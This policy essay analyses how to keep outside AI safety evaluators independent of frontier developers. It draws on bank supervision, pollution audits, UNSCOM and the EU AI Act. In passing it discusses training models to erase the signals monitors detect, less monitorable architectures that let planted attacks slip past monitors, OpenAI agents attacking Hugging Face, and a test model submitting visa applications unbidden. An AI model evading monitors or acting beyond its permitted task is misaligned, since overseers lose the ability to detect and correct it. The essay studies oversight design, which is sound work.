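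The clearer danger is that Goodfire might later have to assess a model it had helped to build. It would be judging its own work, and would have a reason to overlook a fault its advice had caused. For much the same reason, US law has since 2002 barred the accountants who audit a public company from also selling it certain other services, such as bookkeeping. Goodfire's advice could also weaken other assessors' tests. If OpenAI trained a model to remove the signals that Goodfire's tools detect, Apollo might search for the same signals, find none, and wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

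OpenAI could handle this by calling Goodfire a development partner and reserving "assessor" for organisations that report their conclusions to someone outside the company. It should also tell the other three which signals its researchers have trained against. A firm could then do only one of these jobs for a particular model.

### The Forum's conditions

OpenAI's statement that no standards exist is only partly true. On 18 September, two months before the pilot, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. More than a hundred people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, work for evaluators that could benefit from better access. The conditions are voluntary for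 developers, but they provide a useful basis for comparison.

| Condition | The Forum's minimum | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; no ownership or governance by developers; no other significant business with them; no payment that depends on findings | Partly met. Transluce is unpaid and controls its report, apart from the agreed restrictions. Goodfire's role is much closer to a supplier's |
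| Range of views | Several evaluators across the priority risks, free to share how their conclusions differ | Partly met. There are four organisations, but their first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards |
| Transparency | Public methods, terms, findings and evidence; direct contact with the board; only narrow, time-limited redactions | Partly met. Transluce can reach a board committee and publish its terms, but the redactions can cover non-public information generally |
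| Protection from retaliation | Protection against lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report | Not met in Transluce's published terms, which include neither |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees doing similar risk work, with exceptions for third parties' data | Not met |

The pilot therefore does best on the conditions that are easiest for OpenAI to meet, such as inviting four organisations instead of one and letting them describe their terms. OpenAI would find it harder to guarantee that an evaluator can stay after embarrassing the company, and this protection probably matters most in a dispute.

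The time limit on redactions also matters. The Forum would let a developer redact material to protect intellectual property, and Anthropic could have used this exception to justify many of its cuts to METR's November assessment. But under a time limit, Anthropic would have to let METR publish the evidence once rivals could no longer gain much from it, and readers could then check whether METR had described it fairly.

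The Forum also maintains AEF-1, a standard set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Recording the terms in a standard form makes developers easier to compare. If reports on OpenAI and Google both find no serious problem, but OpenAI refused six requests for access and Google refused none, readers should trust the finding about Google more.

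A shared minimum standard could also strengthen evaluators' position. If they all refused to accept less, a developer could no longer choose whoever accepts the weakest terms, and would have to meet the standard or do without an outside assessment. No such agreement seems to hold yet. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it still took part.

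### An illustrative bargain

Some invented figures show how the balance of influence can shift. Suppose an evaluator has asked a developer to change the way it monitors its agents. If the developer refuses, there is a 30% chance of a damaging report, which would cost it $20 million in lost business. The expected loss is

0.3 × $20 million = $6 million

For a developer that cares only about money, a change that is certain to prevent the report is worth up to $6 million, and one that only lowers the chance of the report from 30% to 10% is worth up to $4 million.

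This calculation doesn't depend on whether the change makes the model safer, so the developer would do as much to satisfy an evaluator's mistaken theory as to repair a dangerous fault. An evaluator that can decide whether to publish can therefore get changes that its evidence doesn't justify, even without an explicit threat.

Now suppose the evaluator is afraid of losing access. It would be willing to give up $1 million of its budget to publish the critical report, because it thinks the public should know. But it values its future access at $5 million, and it believes that publishing would add 40 percentage points to its chance of losing that access. The expected cost of publishing is

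0.4 × $5 million = $2 million

An evaluator that acted on these figures would soften the report or drop it. If the developer realised this and lowered its estimate of the chance of a damaging report from 30% to 5%, the most it would pay for a repair would fall from $6 million to $1 million, and a $3 million repair would no longer be worth making. This could happen even if the developer had not threatened anyone or decided to punish criticism, as long as the evaluator thought it might.

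The same evaluator would also be inclined to accept a narrower scope or a weaker conclusion to keep working with the developer. The developer would then be influencing the evaluator, but the published report might still describe the evaluator as independent.

Real evaluators care about more than their budgets, and METR's reports show that an embedded evaluator will criticise its host. Ending access also hurts developers. Faisal notes that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight partly on the grounds that it already hosts organisations like Apollo. That argument would be much weaker if Apollo left in protest. This gives Apollo some leverage, and may explain why Chen objected to Meinke airing the dispute while the talks continued.

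Asking publicly for more access is different from using a report to demand a change to a model. Apollo was trying to get the access it needed to answer the questions in the announcement, and readers could compare its complaint with OpenAI's promises. Apollo would have been steering OpenAI if it had offered to withdraw the complaint in return for an unrelated change to OpenAI's training.

### Private criticism in bank supervision

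Bank supervision shows that inspectors can have a lot of influence through requests that outsiders never see. In the United States, examiners from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) inspect banks' records and interview their staff. At the largest banks, some examiners work all year. When they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism asking the bank's management and board to fix the problem, normally by a set date.

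Although this isn't a formal order, if the bank leaves the matter unresolved, examiners may lower its confidential rating, which can hinder mergers, or their agency may begin formal enforcement. Banks therefore have good reason to comply even when they disagree. They generally can't disclose the criticism, because the law treats it as confidential supervisory information. An outsider can't tell whether a bank changed its practices because an examiner found a real danger or because complying was easier than arguing.

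There are good reasons for the secrecy. If a bank's customers learned that examiners doubted its finances, they might all withdraw their money at once and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. Private criticism also gives a bank time to fix a problem. But outsiders can't easily challenge a bad request or notice when the bank has ignored a good one.

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of the second problem. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to ensure that it quickly fixed the ones they found. The public learned about the findings only after the bank failed.

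Bankers complain instead that examiners issue too many criticisms about paperwork and procedure. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to restrict matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could reasonably be expected to materially harm a bank's finances, and to actual violations of banking law. Examiners could still suggest other improvements, but could not require the bank to act on them. The following month, the Federal Reserve published instructions for its supervisors to concentrate more on material financial risks and less on processes and documentation.

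Narrower criticism would give examiners less room to impose their own ideas of good management. It might also have helped Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors concentrate on the few problems that mattered most. But poor management is often visible before it does financial damage, and an examiner who must show a likely material loss may have to wait too long.

A similar rule for AI evaluators would be risky because the harm is harder to estimate. An evaluator may be able to show that a monitor misses many attacks but not that a catastrophe is likely. The evaluator should still be free to report the weakness. If a regulator wants to attach compulsory consequences to such reports, it could reserve them for faults that meet a published threshold.

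AI companies have a weaker case for secrecy than banks do. A critical report on a bank can start a run that causes the failure it warned about. OpenAI might lose some customers over a critical report, but there is no close equivalent of a bank run. The better reason for confidentiality is that details of a security flaw could help an attacker, and a short delay before publication can remove much of that risk.

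### Fixed terms

A developer that can't end access early has less power over an evaluator. The two could agree on a two-year assessment that the developer can stop only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, with an outside arbitrator to decide whether the reason is genuine. In the invented example, if this reduced the added chance of losing access from 40% to 5%, publishing would cost the evaluator an expected $250,000 instead of $2 million, so the evaluator would publish.

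If the evaluator hoped for another term, the fear would return as the current one ended. A longer, non-renewable term would avoid this. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, partly so that nobody can offer reappointment as a reward. Fifteen years would be far too long for an AI evaluation, but three years followed by a compulsory break might work. The drawback is that an evaluator would have to leave just when it knew the company well, and the field has few replacements.

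Setting the duration won't help much if the scope stays vague. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, but the two sides couldn't agree on what it was there to see. A contract should name the models and training runs, or let the evaluator choose them from a complete list. It should also specify who decides whether a new model is in scope.

### Independent funding

The best evidence on funding comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

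The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the funding alone mattered. A second auditor can also remeasure the smoke from the same chimney, which is much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is scheming. Still, the result is a strong reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

Frontier developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a separate body could use it to assign and pay evaluators. An evaluator that upset one developer would then still have an income. The body would need rules against favouring a small circle of familiar organisations, a concern raised by Bak-Coleman's study of evaluators' boards and staff.

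An evaluator can lose access as well as money. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the companies' models and records to do its work. Independent funding would protect its staff's salaries but not its access, so it works best together with fixed terms.

### Mandatory publication

An evaluator that has to publish can't offer silence in exchange for a change. Return to the damaging report that would cost the developer $20 million. Under a publication rule, the developer can't avert the report by doing what the evaluator wants, but it can repair the fault and have the report mention the repair. If this reduced the damage to $8 million, the repair would be worth

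0.3 × ($20 million − $8 million) = $3.6 million

The developer would still have a reason to fix the fault, but it would be trying to persuade the report's readers that it had done so, and would gain little from a change that pleased only the evaluator. The rule would also help the evaluator refuse a developer's request to drop a finding.

Developers need some time to make repairs before evaluators publish the faults they find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants this as one of its seven principles for outside assessors. Security researchers already follow a similar practice, commonly giving a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. The publication date should be set when the evaluator reports the fault, because a developer that can keep extending the deadline can in effect veto publication.

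The rule should also cover favourable findings and abandoned assessments. Otherwise, a developer could start five assessments, end three that were going badly and advertise the other two. Each evaluator could publicly register its questions before it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and later publish either its findings or an explanation of why it stopped. The evaluator would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could give the full report to a body that can check whether the cuts were necessary.

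## Leaks to rivals, governments and the public

Evaluators who work inside an AI company learn far more than they publish. They may hear which training methods worked, which products are late and which manager ignored a warning. A contract can forbid them to repeat this, but they will still remember it. Employees who talk to the evaluators have to judge how much they may say.

People use the word "leak" for at least four different things, which give power to different people:

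| What leaks | Who gains | What they can do with it | Effect on the developer's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, through theft | The thief and anyone who gets a copy | Run the model without safeguards, or retrain it | Little direct effect |
| Trade secrets, to a rival | The rival | Build a similar model sooner | Pressure to move faster or cut prices |
| Evidence of danger, to the press or lawmakers | The public, legislators and courts | Question the developer and perhaps punish it | Possibly large, but other people have to be persuaded first |
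| Inspection findings, to a state that wants them for another purpose | A government agency | Spy, gain an advantage or apply pressure | Possibly large, and outsiders may never know |

Limits on outgoing data do much more to prevent theft of the weights than the other three, which may need only a conversation.

People who change jobs can take trade secrets with them. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph. Murati told staff it was for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited by Fortune (2026). Gizmodo relayed an allegation from people close to the start-up that he had shared confidential information with its rivals. OpenAI hired him and said it did not share Murati's concerns. An outsider can't tell from these accounts who was right. An inspector who moved between developers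 could face the same suspicion.

Public warnings work differently, because they have influence only by persuading people who are free to question or ignore them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had considerable influence of this kind for a few weeks after he quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could escape human control. American lawmakers were soon calling for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026), and one House Democrat wanted to act "with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Coxon was then due to testify to New York City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

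### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. They had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

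OpenAI has said little about what the dismissed safety researchers did. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

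Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond their job mandates. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he writes that talking to METR was his job.

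The other two cases seem to have been different. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

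The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told METR something he wasn't allowed to. OpenAI could also have had a clear written rule that hardly anyone followed during a hurried investigation. An outsider would need to know what each person shared, which rule covered it and whether OpenAI had enforced that rule before. OpenAI has good reason not to publish all this, since the details might reveal the secrets it wants to protect. But it could publish the rules or show the evidence to a neutral arbitrator.

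The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whoever is right. Suppose METR asks an engineer whether a monitor has ever failed. She might reveal something confidential and lose her job if she answers fully, but probably nothing will happen to her if she says she can't remember. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified. OpenAI's November pilot has a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo, but staff also need to know what they may say.

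The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did include METR in the November pilot, but the pilot was so narrow that the fear about access is harder to rule out.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He also says OpenAI told him it would not have dismissed him without the memo. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, going to the company's own board didn't protect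 him.

### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is a cautionary example because a state used its inspections for another purpose. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq hid much of the evidence, so the inspectors tried to eavesdrop on the people hiding it.

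Scott Ritter, an American inspector, told a Yale Oral History interviewer that he came to UNSCOM straight from the Marine Corps, where he was an intelligence officer. He proposed on a trip to Israel in 1995 that Israeli intelligence supply radio scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry into Iraq. According to a press account archived by CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, the units that concealed weapons used the same encrypted frequencies as Saddam Hussein's personal security. Anyone who could listen to the units could therefore also listen to his security. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, said he warned Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also help someone track Saddam.

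Ritter resigned in August 1998. He later alleged that the Americans had "bullied their way in", taken over the listening operation and never briefed UNSCOM on what they collected. In the same Boston Globe report, archived by Global Policy Forum, Ekéus's successor Richard Butler denied letting the Americans take charge.

The story became public on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe published accounts from sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. By the next day, American officials had acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors. Lippman and Goshko (1999) report in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that the officials called the intelligence a by-product of the weapons search and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam.

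This defence is partly convincing, because the inspectors could hardly have separated the two kinds of radio traffic. But it can't excuse a second operation that the Washington Post described in March. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and sought information unrelated to the commission's mandate. The American government declined to comment, and Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing about the operation.

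The inspections had already been suspended since American and British air strikes in December 1998, but the revelations made a restart less likely. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found that UN officials and diplomats were worried about UNSCOM's survival, and some also feared for the UN's other disarmament work. Iraq's refusal to cooperate and a widening split in the Security Council also contributed to UNSCOM's end (Arms Control Today, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*). The UN replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002.

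The story about spying was true and important, but whoever leaked it may also have wanted to win an argument inside the UN. Time reported that Clinton administration officials were convinced Annan's senior staff had leaked it to discredit Butler, whose confrontational approach Annan disliked.

The spying also made Iraq's obstruction harder to interpret. A government with no hidden weapons might still have kept inspectors away from its leader's bodyguards. The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose that 20% of developers are hiding a serious fault, and that 80% of those refuse some request for access, compared with 10% of the others. The chance that a developer that refuses is hiding a fault is

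(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

If innocent developers believe that inspectors pass secrets to an intelligence agency, perhaps 40% of them will refuse inspection as well. The chance that a developer who refuses is guilty then falls to 33%. These invented figures illustrate how one misuse of inspection can make refusals at every other company less informative.

A developer would have some reason to worry about leaks to governments, because an inspector reading a model's logs might find an unknown way to break into widely used software, which a spy agency would like to keep for itself. The UN faced a similar problem in Iraq, where governments had lent and paid many of the staff of UNSCOM, its weapons inspectorate. It responded by employing the staff of UNSCOM's successor itself. The successor's head, Hans Blix, also accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them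 inspection findings in exchange. AI evaluators could refuse such trades too, although this would be harder if a government employed them.

### Threats that nobody carries out

An inspector can gain influence from a secret without disclosing it. Suppose an evaluator knows about an unreleased product, and that a leak would cost the developer $50 million. The developer puts the chance of a leak at 2% if it gets on well with the evaluator, and at 6% if it rejects the evaluator's advice on some unrelated subject. Taking the advice is then worth up to

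(0.06 − 0.02) × $50 million = $2 million

even if the advice is useless. The evaluator may not even know that the developer is worried.

This differs from the ordinary effect of being watched in how the developer can protect itself, though the two can look alike. A developer might switch on a neglected monitor because METR could notice that it was off, and nobody would call that blackmail. The developer can avoid a bad report on its monitoring by monitoring properly. But having an unreleased product isn't misconduct, so better conduct won't make a leak about it less likely, and the developer can only try to please the evaluator.

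Evaluators can also use real faults as leverage over a developer. An evaluator that threatens to tell a regulator about a dangerous fault unless the developer repairs it before release is giving a fair warning, because the demand concerns the danger it would report. But if it offers to keep quiet in return for a say in the company's research plans, it is using the fault to gain influence over something other than that danger. Blackmail law makes a similar distinction. Revealing a man's affair may be legal, and so may asking him for money, but demanding money to keep the affair secret is generally a crime.

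Many cases will fall between these. For example, an evaluator might demand that a developer retrain a whole model to remove a fault when a simple filter could block it.

Deliberate leaks by established evaluators are probably rare, because an evaluator that leaked secrets would soon lose access to every developer's models. People about to leave the field and governments that a developer can't turn away have less to lose.

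A developer can also weaken a threat to leak a fault by disclosing the fault first. It can't do this with a trade secret, so it needs some assurance that an inspector who leaks one will be caught.

### Safeguards and their prices

A log of the files each inspector opens makes leaks easier to trace. If a newspaper prints details from three documents, and only two of six inspectors opened all three, an investigator can start with those two. A log can also protect honest people. If there had been an agreed record of what OpenAI's staff sent to METR, an arbitrator could have checked it against the rules.

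But the developer can also learn from a log what the inspectors suspect, and perhaps which employee told them where to look. An outside custodian could keep the log and open it only if there were evidence of a leak. The log would still omit anything people said aloud, and an innocent inspector might avoid a relevant file for fear of becoming a suspect.

Barring inspectors from working at two developers at once makes it harder for them to carry fresh secrets between rivals. It also makes developers harder to compare and requires more inspectors, in a field with few qualified people. If four developers each need a team of six, the ban requires 24 people, whereas 12 might be enough if they could divide their time.

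A better version would apply the bar to individuals and let their organisation work for several developers. Separate teams could report their conclusions, without the underlying secrets, to a colleague who compares them. Law firms sometimes use similar barriers between lawyers whose clients have conflicting interests. A gap of several months between assignments would also help, because AI secrets go out of date quickly. These measures would give developers only limited protection, though. California generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so an engineer there can usually leave one AI company and start at a rival the next day.

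Chaperones can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or entering the wrong room. They are much less suitable for interviews, especially at a company that has just dismissed people over their dealings with outsiders. To address a similar problem in Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right in 2002 to interview people without Iraqi officials present, although many scientists were still reluctant to speak alone. An AI developer could reasonably require a chaperone around the machines that hold the weights while allowing private conversations with staff.

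Private conversations are of little use if employees can lose their jobs for what they say. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR and Apollo as recipients, so an engineer who tells one of them about the same danger may have to rely on the developer's own policy for protection.

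Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list if they kept trade secrets confidential and passed serious warnings to a public authority. But some employees would make false or spiteful reports, and a few might use the channel to leak secrets. The protection should therefore cover only information reasonably relevant to a danger. The law should also require the authority to use what it learns only for safety, or the channel could become another way for a state to collect intelligence.

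### When the secret is the evidence

None of these safeguards helps much when the same fact is both a trade secret and a sign of danger. On 1 September, The Information reported on concerns about how well anyone could monitor OpenAI's latest Astra model. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source. They say the article was about "supposed new, less monitorable architectures", meaning model designs whose reasoning would be harder for people to follow. A rival might pay a lot for the details of such a design if it also made the model more capable, but a safety researcher would need the same details to understand why monitoring had become less reliable.

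An evaluator could keep the design secret and publish only its effect, for example that a monitor caught 85 of 100 planted attacks by the old model but only 60 by the new one. Readers would learn how much worse monitoring had become, but they couldn't judge whether the next model would be even harder to monitor, which may depend on the design. A technical expert from outside the company would have to see the design in confidence to assess it.

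Leaking the design to the press wouldn't necessarily be better. The three researchers say the article undermined their work to get several companies to accept limits on unmonitorable designs. This seems plausible, because companies may share less about their designs if they expect to read about them in the news. Such a leak could still be justified if a company had ignored a serious danger and no confidential route had worked.

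Confidentiality also weakens the warnings that do reach the public. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details. Readers had to decide whether to trust people who said they weren't free to explain. A developer can call such a warning vague while enforcing the agreements that prevent the signatories from saying more.

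## Inspectors who belong to a body that can give orders

Two inspectors with the same permissions on a developer's computers can have different influence over the developer if only one belongs to a body that can give orders. METR and the European AI Office, for example, could read the same training log and find the same fault in a model. METR could publish the finding and hope that someone acts on it. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine the developer or take the model off the European market, so the developer might fix the fault before anyone mentions a fine.

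How much an overseer with read-only access can influence a developer therefore depends partly on who has the power to decide. One body can both inspect and decide, as the Commission does. Inspectors can report to a separate body that decides, as nuclear inspectors do. Or the inspector may have no body behind it that can give orders, as with METR at Anthropic. American officials don't fit neatly into any of these arrangements. They have little legal power over AI models, but they buy a lot of software, and a company that hopes to sell to them may treat a request as an order.

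### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office carries out most of that supervision. Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a developer must keep under the Act, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. It has to state its purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, which broadly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It's unclear whether that includes fine-tuning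 a test copy. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

These two articles cover reading and running a model, while Article 93 in effect lets the Commission give orders. It can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

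The same maximum penalty applies to a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading documents. On Lindberg's narrow view, that penalty alone would be enough for accountability because it punishes a refusal to explain, but the Commission can also punish a developer for disobeying its orders.

Officials would probably do much of their steering before any formal decision. Before it requests information, access or measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during a dialogue about measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is quick, and it lets the developer design its own remedy. But if an official hints that a slower release schedule would be welcome, a developer that fears a €1.5 billion fine might offer one even though nobody has shown that it is necessary, and the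 commitment would be recorded as voluntary. Bank examiners get similar results by criticizing banks in private.

A developer has some protection against this. The Commission must hear the developer's side before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The court can also annul a decision if officials used their powers for an improper purpose. But a developer that has offered a commitment in order to avoid a dispute is unlikely to challenge that commitment in court.

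Four months is too short to show how the Commission will use these powers. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. A decision on a frontier model could well take two years too, and the developer might have replaced the model several times by then.

The power to demand documents may matter sooner. When the British MP Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment, the company could refuse without legal penalty. If the Commission needed the same document to check compliance, it could fine Anthropic for refusing.

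### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can most easily show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. Evaluation teams should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and a version of the model with few safeguards. The developer then reports to the AI Office on the model's risks and the tests. The European system is therefore less unified than the Act alone suggests, because private evaluators do some of the inspecting while the Commission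 makes the decisions.

The code also covers outsiders who study a model after its release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them or train on their tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of the outsiders' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator loses this protection by using findings to threaten the developer, although publishing on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat. This is one of the few written rules specifically on evaluators who try to steer a developer. It would also be useful in private contracts, where the two sides could otherwise argue about whether a warning was a threat.

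Even with the code, it is awkward for METR to inspect Anthropic while also advising the AI Office. METR can't fine Anthropic and presumably can't hand over the company's secrets, but it may influence how the AI Office, which can issue fines, thinks about risk. METR's expertise is a good reason for the AI Office to hire it, and a good reason to publish any advice that could affect a company METR is inspecting.

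### Voluntary review in Washington

The American system looks much weaker on paper. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a 2 June executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered.

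The companies had reasons to cooperate anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory. In May, before the order, sources at the leading companies were cooperating with the White House, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) explained that the companies wanted to avoid "more draconian steps". The threat of regulation can therefore have some of the same effects as regulation.

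Under a memorandum of 6 June, the government can also end contracts with technology suppliers that have repeatedly acted against administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

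Suppose a government tester comments that a model refuses too many requests from the military, which isn't a safety fault. The tester can't order the developer to change the model. But if the developer earns $500 million a year from federal contracts, and believes that ignoring the comment would add 5 percentage points to its chance of losing them, making the change is worth up to $25 million a year. The government is entitled, as a customer, to ask for a product it likes, but when it learns about the product through a safety inspection, the developer can't tell which comments concern safety and which are a customer's preferences.

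Publishing the rules of the review would help, because companies can't easily object that an official has gone beyond them if the public doesn't know what they permit. The White House hasn't done so. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details when officials prepared to brief them in August (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), and the finished framework was still secret in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

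The June order also lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to the strongest models. This goes beyond inspection because it affects who can use a model, and a favoured company could gain an advantage.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its own models and have an internal team, then an external auditor, check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults.

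The accord therefore has the auditor report to a body that can give orders, but that body is the developer's own board. Financial auditing works this way in many companies. A conscientious board could do a lot in response to a critical report, but a board that disliked the report could do nothing. The accord, which Trump called morally binding, imposes no penalty for that.

Two months later, after a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies committed to forming the internal team and hiring the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting by then (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also lists a roadmap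 for technical safety controls, due by 31 December, and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company could therefore keep its promises even if it hired an auditor on December 31, a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and received the first report in 2028. The dates are still useful because an outsider can check them, and a company that misses one will have to explain itself to officials who may be about to buy its products.

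Those officials belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in October. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The FTC can take companies to court for misleading customers. The intelligence director oversees agencies that might want to use safety findings for espionage. That kind of misuse badly damaged the UN's inspections in Iraq. A developer reporting an incident to the task force has good reason to wonder which of them will use the report.

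A State Department spokesman said the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 16 October, the task force was telling developers to report such incidents and warning that "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies had signed a voluntary accord 17 days earlier.

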